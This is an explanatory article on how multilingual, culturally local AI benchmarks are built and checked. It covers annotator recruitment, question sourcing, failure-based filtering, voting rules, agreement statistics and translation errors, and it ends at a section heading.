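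The team, mostly at Google, first collected items for 29 countries by extracting them from Wikidata, a free online database, and asking Gemini 1.5 Pro to suggest more. Landmarks and historical events made up about 90% of the results, and there was little on food and clothing. The team therefore asked community members about food, clothing and festivals, but only in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Mexico, because this cost more than the other methods. It produced about 200 items per topic that those methods had missed.

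Three annotators from the country also checked each of the model's suggestions in the least searched-for 30% of each list, and one "yes" was enough to keep an item. Stepanyan and colleagues chose this rule because a dish may be well known in one region and unknown in another.

Accepting an item on one annotator's vote keeps more real items than requiring two votes, but it also lets in more false ones. Suppose a third of a country's people know a real dish. The chance that at least one of three annotators knows it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, while the chance that at least two know it is about 26%. Now suppose the model has invented a dish, and each annotator has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it. The dish gets through 27% of the time with one vote and 3% of the time with two. The one-vote rule therefore suits a list of candidates better than an answer key, and anyone who builds a benchmark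 from SCALE should check the items again.

### What "native speaker" does and does not guarantee

Most of these projects rely on native speakers, but the term is vague. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, argue that researchers use it inconsistently. It mixes up the age at which people learned a language, the order and setting in which they learned their languages, and their social or cultural identity. An editorial, *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test*, adds that the term may be biased towards people who speak only one language, although many children grow up with several.

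Someone who grew up speaking Swahili in Nairobi and moved to London at the age of ten is a native speaker by most definitions. Someone who grew up speaking Dholuo in western Kenya, learned Swahili at school and now uses it every day at work in Nairobi may not count as one, but is much more likely to know what a matatu ride costs.

*Native Design Bias* defines a "Western native" as someone who learned English from native speakers from countries such as the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia or Canada. Everyone else belongs to the other group. This definition would oddly put someone who grew up speaking English with Nigerian parents in Lagos in the same group as people who learned it as adults.

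For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), researchers needed participants who could follow complicated English sentences. They avoided the term "native speaker" and required English to be both the participant's first language and the one they used most. The second condition screens out people who have since switched to another language.

That is enough for a test of grammar, but a cultural benchmark also needs people who know the place. SCALE required annotators to be native to the country and fluent in its main language. This guarantees more local knowledge, but because only one language counts per country, it can exclude a Tamil speaker in India who doesn't speak Hindi. Builders could instead ask where people have lived, for how long and how recently, along with their age, education and dialect. Such differences affect the questions. In one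 Global PIQA group, the Kenyan writers of Swahili questions focused on city life, while the Tanzanian writers focused on homes and villages.

A strict rule can also exclude the people willing to do the work. Second-language speakers wrote the Hawaiian questions in Global PIQA, and native speakers then checked them.

### Does an annotator's background change the result?

An annotator's background affects some kinds of labeling. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite work by Pei and Jurgens showing that demographics influence which texts people find offensive, and work by Jiang and others showing that social and political attitudes affect what people label as sexist. These are matters of judgment. A question about a bus fare has a correct answer, so background mainly affects whether a person knows it. Many questions about manners or customs fall somewhere in between.

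*Rethinking Annotation* (2022) questions whether annotation needs native speakers at all. In its experiment, language learners at three proficiency levels labeled text with the help of dictionaries or machine translation. The four tasks included judging sentiment and picking out names. Models trained on data based on the learners' labels did about as well as models trained on the correct labels.

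The result doesn't apply well to cultural benchmarks. The learners labeled existing text and didn't have to think of questions about local life. They could also have found in a dictionary that *mbao* means timber. A model can often learn from data with some wrong labels, but every wrong answer in a benchmark's key penalizes a model that gives the right one.

Some evidence suggests that it matters who designs the questions. Bagheri Nezhad points to HESEIA and SAFARI, two projects in which communities helped design the data, and concludes that their involvement changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations appeared. He also cites DaKultur, which found automatically translated data inadequate for testing knowledge of Danish culture and got better results with data from native speakers. Neither finding shows how much of the benefit comes from contributors being native speakers and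 how much from their living in the place.

### Pay, consent and control

Fair pay depends on where people live. The £8 an hour for Javanese writers compares well with the Indonesian minimum wage, but it is about half what XCOPA's translators earned. Readers can't judge an hourly rate unless a benchmark's builders also report the country and how long each question took. Unpaid work raises a fairness problem too, because only people who can work without pay will volunteer.

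One Global PIQA group recruited Algerian and Moroccan volunteers through open community channels. The volunteers gave informed consent, could withdraw, and provided no identifying information. Withdrawal is much harder after publication because others may already have copied the data.

Privacy can conflict with the need to know who wrote a benchmark. *Global PIQA* lists its authors but doesn't link them to their languages, because some didn't want strangers to contact them about other projects. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, who want fuller reporting, also warn against collecting sensitive personal details without need. Builders could publish summaries, such as how many writers live in the country and how many grew up in villages, but a summary wouldn't protect the only writer in a language like Ekpeye.

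Contributors may also care about what happens to their questions. Global PIQA's Creative Commons license lets people share and adapt the data, but the organizers forbid training AI systems on the questions or on synthetic data made from them. The ban protects the test as well as contributors' wishes, since a model that has seen the answers can score well without the knowledge being tested. But anyone can download the questions, so the ban depends largely on developers choosing to respect it.

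Communities can have a say before recruitment begins. Global PIQA's organizers write that more languages aren't necessarily better, and that communities should help decide whether and how a benchmark includes their languages. The Hawaiian authors distinguish Hawaiian ways of thinking from foreign ones, and warn that how researchers represent data can import an outside framework. *The State and Fate* recommends involving communities in choosing the tasks, the grading criteria and the failures to look for, as well as in translating and checking.

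Global PIQA gave its question writers partial control. They chose their topics, wrote in their own dialects and could mark questions as culturally specific. The organizers required every question to test common sense and have two possible answers, and they set the rules for choosing the 100 questions that would represent each language.

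## How do builders find questions that are local?

Global PIQA let its contributors choose their own topics, and many of their questions weren't culturally specific. Other builders start from material that is already local, such as exams or popular web pages, or give writers a more specific task.

### Collecting local exams

For *INCLUDE*, Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice exam questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. They looked for school and university exams, professional exams such as those for doctors and lawyers, and exams for regional licenses, such as the driving test. Programs extracted the questions from PDFs and web pages. Native speakers then checked the output against the original documents, corrected mistakes and removed questions that depended on a picture or a table. About 40% of the questions came from existing benchmarks, including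 ArabicMMLU, CMMLU and similar sets for Turkish and Persian.

Builders of national benchmarks find questions in much the same way. For the Korean benchmark *KMMLU*, Son, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a program to download 371,002 questions from sources such as license tests, a civil service exam and the university entrance exam. Removing duplicates and badly extracted questions left 243,777, of which 35,030 form the test. One test question asks how far the outer wall of an apartment building must be from the edge of a road under Korean regulations. CMMLU has about 11,500 questions on 67 topics, according to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024). IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?* describes MILU, which covers 41 subjects in 11 Indian languages.

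Exam questions sound natural because they aren't translated. Son and colleagues compared 450 KMMLU questions with 570 MMLU questions that GPT-4 had translated into Korean, and rated the KMMLU questions much more natural. They weren't neutral, since they were judging their own benchmark, but the result is unsurprising.

Only 20.4% of the sampled KMMLU questions required knowledge of Korean customs, social norms or law. In INCLUDE, 34.4% of the questions come from subjects such as mathematics and physics, which are the same everywhere. Another 18.8% concern local laws and procedures, and 16.4% concern a region's history or culture. The remaining 30.4%, such as questions about business practices, may depend on the region to some degree. These shares are rough because Romanou and colleagues labeled whole exams rather than single questions.

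The local questions reveal gaps that an overall score hides. GPT-4 had the best score on KMMLU, about 60%, compared with 53% for HyperCLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver. But on Korean history, HyperCLOVA X scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 35%. *KMMMU* (2026), which introduces a Korean exam benchmark with pictures, cites a similar pattern in KMMLU-Pro, a set of Korean professional exams. The gap between scores on translated MMLU and on the Korean exams was small in medicine but much larger in law, which varies more from country to country.

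Romanou and colleagues found a similar pattern in history, where they could hold the subject constant. They compared GPT-4o's scores on national and world history exams within each language. The model did worse on national history in every language except Telugu. This may be partly because national history exams go into more detail, since students spend more time on their own country.

Exams leave out most everyday knowledge and may reward the official version of disputed history. Copyright creates further gaps. Son and colleagues removed many questions on the Korean language, medicine and finance because of copyright restrictions.

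Models may also have seen the questions in training, since AI developers can download the same web pages as benchmark builders. Son and colleagues checked whether models could recite KMMLU questions and found that they couldn't. This makes memorization less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model can learn an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months. This delays access to the compiled files, but the original exams are still online.

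### Starting from popular web pages

Wikipedia has pages on many local topics that exams don't cover, such as radio stations and pop singers. For MultiLoKo, Hupkes and Bogoychev took the 6,000 Wikipedia pages visited most between 2016 and 2021 in each of 31 languages. From each page, a program selected a passage of about 3,000 characters around a random word.

Annotators then rated how local each topic was on a scale from 1 to 5:

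| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known only in a small area | A local radio station |
| 2 | Of regional interest | A provincial politician |
| 3 | Known across one country | A national media figure |
| 4 | Known in several countries | A celebrity with some following abroad |
| 5 | Known worldwide | Cristiano Ronaldo |

The team dropped every topic that scored above 3. (An appendix gives nearly the opposite rule, which would have left only the famous topics and is presumably a slip.)

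Native speakers wrote questions about the remaining passages. Each question had to have one short answer, make sense without the passage and require combining information from different parts of it. The answer had to stay true over time. A writer couldn't ask how many medals the Dutch runner Sifan Hassan has won, because she may win more, but could ask how many she won between 2018 and 2022. In a pilot, most questions in some languages required working with numbers, so the team limited such questions to 10%.

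Native speakers from a second company reviewed the questions. Two more people then answered each question while looking at the passage, and the team discarded it if either disagreed with the expected answer. This left 500 questions per language. Human translators and Google Translate each put the non-English questions into English and the English ones into the other 30 languages, so researchers can compare local questions with translated ones.

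These steps find local topics, but not necessarily things that local people know. A radio station in a small Swedish town counts as highly local, yet most Swedes may never have heard of it. The two people who answered each question had the passage to read, so their answers couldn't reveal this problem.

Wikipedia also leaves out a lot of everyday life. It has pages about singers and politicians, but is much less likely to cover what a matatu conductor means by *mbao*. Since the team chose pages by language rather than by country, the Spanish questions are probably about several countries, which Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge.

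Most models have probably been trained on Wikipedia, and Hupkes and Bogoychev warn that a developer could raise a model's score by training it more heavily on Wikipedia. They kept half of the questions private and drew that half from the less visited pages to test models on more obscure topics. Models averaged 21% on the private half and 24% on the public half.

### Filling in templates

A model may get a local question wrong because it lacks the facts, or because it has them and reasons badly. *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question templates in 20 countries to try to separate these causes.

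The team wrote 100 templates with gaps for local details. In one, the question is how many of four listed gifts are suitable for a friend's wedding in a particular country. Each template has labels for the type of reasoning it requires and the aspect of culture it covers. There are seven types of reasoning, such as causal, spatial and mathematical, and 22 aspects of culture, including food and funerals.

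Two people per country, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, filled in the templates and could skip any that made no sense in their country. They wrote each question in English, with one right answer and three wrong ones that were plausible in the same country, so that a model couldn't rule out the foreign options. They then translated it into the local language. Each question also has a true and a false version written as statements, in both languages. The result is 1,977 questions, or 11,862 test items including all the variants. Three other native speakers per country answered every question, and all three chose the same answer 90.9% of the time on average.

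This method is cheap. Annotators received $9 for every ten templates they completed, so writing and translating the whole set cost about $1,800, not counting the checks.

The team tested 21 models, which averaged 66.0%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned on scored highest, at 86.5%. On multiple-choice questions, commercial reasoning models scored 1.3 points lower in the local language than in English, while open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored 6.8 points lower.

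Open-weight models judged 56.6% of the true/false statements correctly when each was scored alone, but they got both statements in a pair right only 18.2% of the time. Flipping a coin for each statement would get 25% of pairs right. The models must often have given the same answer to both statements, so their scores on single statements are weak evidence of what they know.

Mathematical questions were the hardest type for 20 of the 21 models. The five hardest templates are all "how many" questions, and models got the wedding gift question right only 37.5% of the time. The easiest template is about where a friend with a certain last name was probably born, and models got it right 92.5% of the time.

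A model that never miscounts can still score low on counting questions if it misjudges which gifts are suitable. If it judges each of the four gifts correctly 80% of the time, it gets all four right only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. Its score will be somewhat higher than that because two mistakes sometimes cancel out. So the templates keep the form of the question constant, but they don't fully separate reasoning from local knowledge.

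Templates also limit which questions a test can include. The Macaron team removed templates that didn't carry over from one country to another, so a question about matatu slang is unlikely to fit. Most countries share the remaining topics, such as weddings, last names and school systems. The annotators wrote in English first, so the local-language questions are translations, although the translators knew the subject. 37 of the 40 annotators had a university degree, so Macaron has the same bias towards educated writers as Global PIQA.

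### Asking experts for questions and grading rules

Some local knowledge can't be tested with multiple-choice questions or one-word answers. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes how 261 Indian experts wrote a test of 2,278 open-ended questions and the rules for grading the answers. The experts include a Punjabi composer, a chess grandmaster and a professor of architecture who specializes in the temples of Odisha, a state in eastern India. The questions cover ten areas, such as food, law and religion, in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use.

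For each question, an expert wrote an ideal answer, an English translation and a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. Other experts reviewed the work. A second model then checks which criteria a model's answer meets, and the score is the share of available points earned. Suppose the question is why a temple in Odisha has a certain kind of tower. The expert might give five points for naming the style, three for explaining its religious meaning and two for not confusing it with southern Indian styles. An answer that names the style and avoids the confusion but doesn't explain the meaning would get 7 out of 10.

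This allows partial credit and doesn't require particular wording, but it also makes a specialist's view of the subject the standard. A professor of temple architecture knows many things that most people in Odisha don't, so a model could do badly on such questions and still be useful to ordinary people there. OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to compare languages, because the questions differ from one language to another.

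### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many local questions are easy for the best models, and a test they all pass can't show which is better. OpenAI therefore tried each IndQA question on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept only those that most of these models failed.

*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,055 reasoning questions in French, Spanish and Chinese. Native speakers wrote them about grammar, wordplay, local traditions and mathematics with local content. One Spanish question asks for flight dates for a trip to Cancún in 2026 that includes the Día de la Candelaria and two full weekends at the beach. Answering it requires knowing that the holiday is on February 2. The team kept a question only if at least three of these five models failed it: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick.

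This kind of selection lowers the scores of the models used as the filter. Suppose writers produce 1,000 questions, each of the five filter models would get 60% of them right, and the models' errors are unrelated. The number of questions that exactly three models fail is then 1,000 × 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6², or about 230, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three models out of five. The same calculation for four and five failures gives the other rows.

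| Filter models that fail | Questions kept | Correct answers on these questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 230 | 460 |
| 4 of 5 | 77 | 77 |
| 5 of 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 317 | 537 |

The five models give 5 × 317 = 1,585 answers to the remaining questions, and 537 are correct, so their average score falls from 60% to 34%. An equally good sixth model that wasn't used in the filter would still score 60%, and even a model that gets 50% right would outscore all five.

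In practice, models tend to fail the same questions, so the sixth model's score would fall too and its advantage would be smaller. Son and colleagues, for example, also released KMMLU-Hard, a subset of KMMLU that they describe as 4,104 questions that at least one of four models failed. HyperCLOVA X, one of the four, scored 53.4% on the full test but 17.1% on this subset, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Alibaba's Qwen-72B-Chat, which wasn't one of the four, fell from 47.3% to 22.6%, going from six points behind HyperCLOVA X to more than five points ahead. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, HyperCLOVA X was ahead again, by 27.1% to 18.2%. HyperCLOVA X's drop from 53.4% to 17.1% is larger than the stated rule can explain, so the actual selection was probably stricter.

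MultiNRC includes only questions that at least three of five filter models got wrong, so those five can't average much above 40%, however good they are. In the published results, versions of these five average about 26%, and the best score by any model is 49%. Scale AI, which built the test, presents the low scores as evidence of a large gap in cultural reasoning. Because of the filtering, however, they don't show how often models fail the reasoning questions that native speakers come up with.

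The ranking is also uncertain. OpenAI's o3-pro came first with 49.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.1%. Since Gemini was used to filter the questions and o3-pro wasn't, Gemini might have outscored o3-pro on the unfiltered questions.

The filter could also distort comparisons between languages. Fabbri and colleagues had native speakers translate the mathematics and tradition questions into English. Models scored 19.1 points higher on the mathematics questions in English than in Spanish, 12.5 points higher than in Chinese, and only 1.0 point higher than in French. The filter could explain some of this gain, because the models used in it had failed many of these questions in the original language, sometimes by chance, and could get them right on a second try. It can't be the main explanation, because GPT-4o, which wasn't in the filter, gained 23.6 points on the Spanish mathematics questions.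 The tradition questions went through the same filter and showed little gain on average.

OpenAI selected IndQA questions that GPT-4o and o3 failed, and it acknowledges that this filter may put its own models at a disadvantage compared with other companies' models. It plans to use IndQA to measure progress within a family of models instead, but the filter will also make later OpenAI models that weren't used in it seem to have improved more than they really have.

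Selecting questions that models fail also increases the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key. A good model will nearly always be marked wrong on these, so almost all 20 stay in the test, along with about 311 of the 980 sound questions. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to about 6%. To guard against this, Fabbri and colleagues had native speakers check every question and answer. A second group then confirmed that at least three models had really failed.

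Builders can make a test hard in fairer ways. Son and colleagues built the main KMMLU test from the questions that human test-takers most often got wrong, which doesn't single out any model. KMMLU-Pro drops questions that at least four of seven small models can answer, so the largest models don't affect the selection directly. Builders who filter with leading models could publish a random sample of the questions they discarded, so others can estimate how much the filter changed the scores.

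## How is a question checked against local knowledge?

A developer in California who sees a model fail a question about weddings in northern Nigeria can't tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong. Benchmark builders therefore ask other people from the region to check the questions before publication, though some checks catch far more mistakes than others.

### Reading the answer, or giving it

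In the simplest check, a second native speaker reads the question together with its answer. Native speakers checked 97.8% of the local questions in *Global PIQA* more than once. At least one speaker had approved each question before the final review, but the reviewers still changed 7.3% of the questions in the original language. Some of these changes only fixed typos, but others corrected wrong answers.

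A reviewer who sees the answer may also accept it even if they wouldn't have given it themselves. Someone from Mombasa who reads that *mbao* means twenty shillings in Nairobi will probably believe it.

Checking is safer when the checkers answer without seeing the key, as they did in some Global PIQA groups. Those checkers matched the key 95.1% of the time. Each question had two options, so some matches could have been lucky guesses, and correcting for this suggests that the checkers knew about 90% of the answers.

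When a single checker disagrees with the answer key, the builder doesn't know which is wrong. The checker may not know the custom, or the custom may differ between towns. With several checkers, the builder can count how many agree with the key.

### BLEnD: five people supply the answers

For *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries and regions the same everyday questions and built the answer key from their replies.

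At least two people from each place proposed questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" Native speakers translated the templates from English into 12 other languages.

Five people from each place then answered every question, with up to three short answers each. They were native speakers who had lived there for more than half their lives, although the team couldn't fully meet this condition for North Korea. If someone didn't know an answer, the team asked another person, and stopped after more than five people had said they didn't know. One or two local people removed replies that misunderstood the question and merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep".

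The most common answer got 3.16 votes out of five on average, so people often disagreed about their own country. About one person per question said they didn't know, with averages ranging from 0.42 in South Korea to 1.91 in northern Nigeria. This suggests that the shared templates suit some places better than others.

BLEnD uses the votes differently in its two formats. In the 15,000 short-answer questions, a model's reply is correct if it matches any respondent's answer, so a snack that one person named counts as much as one that all five named. In the 37,557 multiple-choice questions, only the most common answer is correct. The team dropped questions on which every answer had a single vote, but an answer can still count as correct with two votes out of five.

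The model scores date from 2024 and are now out of date. Models averaged 79.2% on English short-answer questions about the United States and 12.2% on Amharic ones about Ethiopia. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 31.6 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean. Part of the gap between countries may come from the scoring program. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that it misses some correct answers because it can't recognize every form of a word.

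### CulturalBench: four votes out of five

*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) had people write the questions and then discarded the weak ones by vote. It built on the writing system in *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which had produced 252 questions in one-hour workshops with 45 people.

A writer describes something from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. A language model turns this into a question with four options, which the writer can edit. The writer then tries the question on a model and gets suggestions for making it harder, such as negating it. Each person can write only a few questions, with a limit of three to seven depending on the region, which keeps any one writer from dominating a country's questions.

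Writers produced more than 3,600 questions in English. The researchers removed those that weren't about a particular place, leaving over 3,000. They then recruited five people through Prolific for each of 45 countries and regions. They chose these people by nationality and where they had lived before age 18. Each person could choose several options, say none was correct, or say they didn't know.

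A question stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five people who answered it chose the same answer. This rule removed more than 40% of the questions put to a vote, leaving 1,696.

The rejected questions weren't necessarily wrong. If the five voters are a random sample of the country, a custom's chance of passing depends on how many people share it:

| Share of people who would choose the answer | Chance that at least 4 of 5 voters do |
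|---|---|
| 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 34% |
| 80% | 74% |
| 90% | 92% |

Keeping only questions on which at least four of five voters agree with the key favors customs that nearly everyone shares. It also raises the human score that models are compared with, because the voters must average at least 80% on the questions that pass. The human score of 92.4% that Chiu and colleagues report is partly a result of this selection.

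Letting people choose several options was useful because 142 of the benchmark's questions have more than one correct answer. For example, a person asked which utensils Chinese people usually use may reasonably choose both chopsticks and spoons. In the benchmark's hard version, a model must judge each of the four options as true or false and get all four right. Models averaged 20.9% on the questions with several correct answers and 49.6% on the others, while people's scores on the two kinds of question differed by only 6.1 points. The best model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 61.4% on the hard version and 89.6% on ordinary multiple choice.

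### Is the answer different elsewhere?

A vote can show that local people accept an answer, but not that the answer is specific to where they live. If people in Greece, Iran and Mexico all give the same answer, a model with information only about Greece will be marked correct for all three countries.

BLEnD could look for this problem because it asked the same questions everywhere. It translated the answers into English and counted the words shared by each pair of countries or regions. The overlap was greatest between Indonesia and its province of West Java, between the United States and the United Kingdom, and between Spain and Mexico. It was smallest between northern Nigeria and each of Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. This is a rough measure, since people in two countries can both answer "rice" and mean very different dishes.

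BLEnD's multiple-choice questions use answers from other countries as the wrong options, so a model has to tell countries apart, which it can sometimes do just by associating an option with the country. Chiu and colleagues tested a program that ignored the question and picked the option closest in meaning to the country's name, as measured by a language model's numerical representations of words. The program scored 40.4% on CulturalBench's multiple-choice version, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 made a similar mistake on BLEnD's short-answer questions about West Java, often answering food questions with *seblak*, a famous local dish.

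Most benchmark builders don't have replies from 16 places, so they have someone label the questions instead. *Global PIQA* counts a question as culturally specific if it uses words that don't translate well into English, involves a particular tradition or saying, or has an answer that probably varies by region.

Names of people and cities didn't count, and neither did foods with common English names, such as corn and rice. The organizers excluded these foods so that stereotypes about who eats what wouldn't affect the labels. They accepted a question as culturally specific if its writers had marked it that way.

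A question about keeping *ugali*, a stiff maize porridge, from sticking to the pot meets the first criterion, although a cook anywhere could answer it. Thellmann and colleagues, following Global MMLU's approach, asked annotators to name the kind of knowledge a question requires and to ignore anything it only mentions. By that standard, the *ugali* question needs no special knowledge, while the *mbao* question needs knowledge of a dialect. A builder could also test this directly by giving the questions to people from another country. If they do as well as local people, the questions don't require local knowledge.

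### What a national majority hides

Suppose a fifth of a country's people have their own wedding custom and the other four fifths share another. If an answer needs votes from at least four of five randomly chosen people to become the key, the minority's custom will become the key 0.7% of the time and the majority's 74% of the time. When the majority's custom is the key, a model that describes the minority's custom is marked wrong. About a third of the time, none of the five voters belongs to the minority.

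Chiu and colleagues partly fixed this for the United Kingdom and the United States. They took questions that had failed because most voters said they didn't know the answer, and sent them to people living in the relevant region, such as Wales. Prolific didn't let them select people this precisely in most other countries. The method also depends on voters admitting that they don't know, so it doesn't help when the majority confidently chooses its own custom.

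Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, examined how much a single national answer can miss regional differences in India. They asked 25 people, five from each of five regions, 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted a region's answer if at least four of its five people gave it. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, but they shared the same answer on only 52 of these (39.4%). For a question about games at harvest festivals, the answer was *jallikattu*, a bull-taming contest, in the south and kite flying in central India.

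The 39.4% figure probably understates agreement across India. The team treated "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive clothes. The usual gift for new parents was jewelry in the north and bangles, a type of jewelry, in the south. With five people per region, some of the differences will also be due to chance. But even if the true figure were twice as high, about a fifth of these questions would have no single Indian answer.

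A national answer key can also hide a model's regional bias. When Madhusudan and colleagues asked eight recent models 79 of the questions without naming a region, the models chose answers from northern and central India 30–40% more often than expected. If most of a benchmark's Indian voters came from those regions, this bias would raise the models' scores.

*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) criticizes BLEnD and several other benchmarks for letting a few annotators represent a whole group, which hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. BLEnD's builders acknowledge that their five respondents sometimes came from the same part of a country, a problem that adding more people from the same area wouldn't solve.

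*Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged situations in their own country, perhaps because they know the exceptions. Requiring a near-unanimous vote may therefore discard questions that local people understand in detail and keep ones that match a simple picture of the country.

*Whose Norms?* recommends reporting how opinions are distributed, as well as the majority's choice. If 60% of people say that clothes are the usual gift and 40% say jewelry, a builder could check whether a model's answers reflect that split. This check requires asking many more than five people, because when three of five give an answer, the true share in the population could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

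Answers also go out of date. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which introduces a test of AI risks across cultures, notes that laws and norms change, so builders need to collect new judgments periodically. The recorded fare for a particular matatu ride could be wrong within months, while *mbao* may keep meaning twenty shillings for years.

### How much do annotators agree?

Builders often sum up agreement between annotators in one number, which can be misleading. Thellmann and colleagues had three professional annotators label 100 questions from Danish citizenship and residence tests as culturally sensitive or agnostic. Of the 300 labels, 277 were "sensitive". All three annotators agreed on 84 questions, and the majority chose "agnostic" for only three. The votes must therefore have fallen like this:

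| Annotators who chose "sensitive" | Questions |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 82 |
| 2 of 3 | 15 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 |
| 0 of 3 | 2 |

Three annotators form three pairs. All three pairs agree when the annotators are unanimous, and one pair agrees when they split two to one. Pairwise agreement is therefore (84 × 3 + 16 × 1) / 300, or .893.

Annotators who mostly choose "sensitive" would often agree even if they didn't read the questions. Agreement coefficients try to correct for this:

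coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1, the two coefficients the team used, have the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha but define chance agreement differently.

**Fleiss' kappa** adjusts agreement for how often two labels drawn at random from all 300 would match. The share of "sensitive" labels is 277/300, or .923, so the expected match rate is .923² + .077², or about .858. The observed agreement of .893 is only slightly higher, so kappa is (.893 − .858) / (1 − .858), or .25.

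Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement between two labels as 2 × .923 × .077, or about .142, which is 1 minus kappa's estimate of chance agreement. AC1 is therefore (.893 − .142) / (1 − .142), or .88.

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa is calculated as if annotators had assigned every label at random. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that people guess less when one label dominates. Its term for chance agreement can never exceed .5, according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, and falls toward zero as the labels become more one-sided.

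Kraemer and colleagues defend kappa, arguing that high reliability is hard to achieve when the cases are very similar. Nearly all the Danish questions, for example, are sensitive, so they provide little evidence that the annotators can recognize an agnostic question. When one annotator chose "sensitive", another agreed 94% of the time, but agreement fell to 30% when one chose "agnostic". Kappa is low because of the 30% figure, which has little effect on AC1.

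AC1 can also be high when annotators are careless. If three annotators ignored the questions and chose "sensitive" at random 92.3% of the time, their expected AC1 would be about .84, not far below the real .88, while their kappa would be about zero. But kappa can mislead when comparing groups. It was higher for Norwegian (.44) than for Danish, although the Norwegian annotators were unanimous on only 65% of questions. In Estonian, where 22 questions were sensitive and 78 agnostic, the two coefficients were much closer, with a kappa of .83 and an AC1 of .91.

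In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) advise builders to choose their main coefficient in advance, so that they can't pick the most flattering one later. They also recommend reporting raw agreement, how common each label is and at least one other coefficient. For the Danish data, a builder should also report the 94% and 30%, which are easier to interpret than either coefficient, and a margin of error. Kappa's 95% confidence interval runs from −.05 to .51, so even the .25 is very uncertain. Adding more agnostic questions to the sample would reduce that uncertainty most.

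Builders also shouldn't describe an AC1 value with the usual verbal scale for kappa, which calls .61 to .80 "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that this scale isn't appropriate for AC1.

### Can a model do the checking?

Thellmann and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label questions as sensitive or agnostic. It matched the human majority on 90.6% of 500 questions originally written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish. It matched the human labels on only 73.3% of 217 questions from Global MMLU Lite.

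On the native questions, GPT-5.2 mostly erred by labeling agnostic questions as sensitive. It did this for 35 questions and missed 12 sensitive ones. On Global MMLU Lite, it mostly erred the other way, missing 38% of the sensitive questions. People had judged that 59 of the 217 required regional knowledge, but GPT-5.2 labeled 23 of these as requiring no special knowledge.

In trial runs on other questions from Lite, the model had missed American settings that were implied rather than named, for example by the use of miles or dollars. The team added instructions about such cues, but the model still had difficulty with them in the final test. A model trained largely on American text may treat an American setting as neutral, which would be a serious weakness in a tool for finding Western bias.

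The average of 90.6% also doesn't show the differences between languages. In Swedish, GPT-5.2 was right 93% of the time, compared with 59% for calling every question sensitive. In Danish, it was right 92% of the time, less than the 97% for calling every question sensitive.

People also found it difficult to classify the Global MMLU Lite questions by the kind of knowledge they required. On average, 77% of a question's annotators picked the most common answer. GPT-5.2 matched the human result 74.2% of the time, so it did almost as well as a typical annotator. However, a vote partly cancels out different people's mistakes, while a model that overlooks miles and dollars will probably overlook them again if a builder runs it five times.

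Models newer than GPT-5.2 may label questions better, but checking the answers is a different task. A model can recognize that a question about a matatu fare is local without knowing the fare. To check the answer, it would have to know the fare, and the benchmark is meant to test whether it does. If builders let a model reject answers it doesn't recognize, they would lose the questions that show what the model doesn't know.

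Models can help sort replies, but people still need to review the results. In the Indian study, GPT-4o first judged whether two regions had given the same answer, and reviewers overruled it 28.9% of the time. Madhusudan and colleagues later used the newer Gemini 3 Flash to grade models' answers. It agreed with human graders on 87–88% of a sample of 200, while the human graders agreed with each other on 97%.

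Showing people a model's suggestions can also distort the check. The two reviewers in the Indian study agreed perfectly (a kappa of 1.0) on whether four of five people had given the same answer, but both could see GPT-4o's verdict while they worked. Thellmann and colleagues avoided this by comparing GPT-5.2 with the labels people had given before any model-assisted review.

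## How are translations checked, and what do their errors cost?

A translated question usually keeps the answer key of the English original, so a translation error can make the key wrong even if the new text reads well. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MMLU. The English question is about whether an action is morally wrong, but the French version translates "wrong" as *faux*, which means factually false. A model that answered the English question correctly got the French one wrong.

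### From the English text to a first draft

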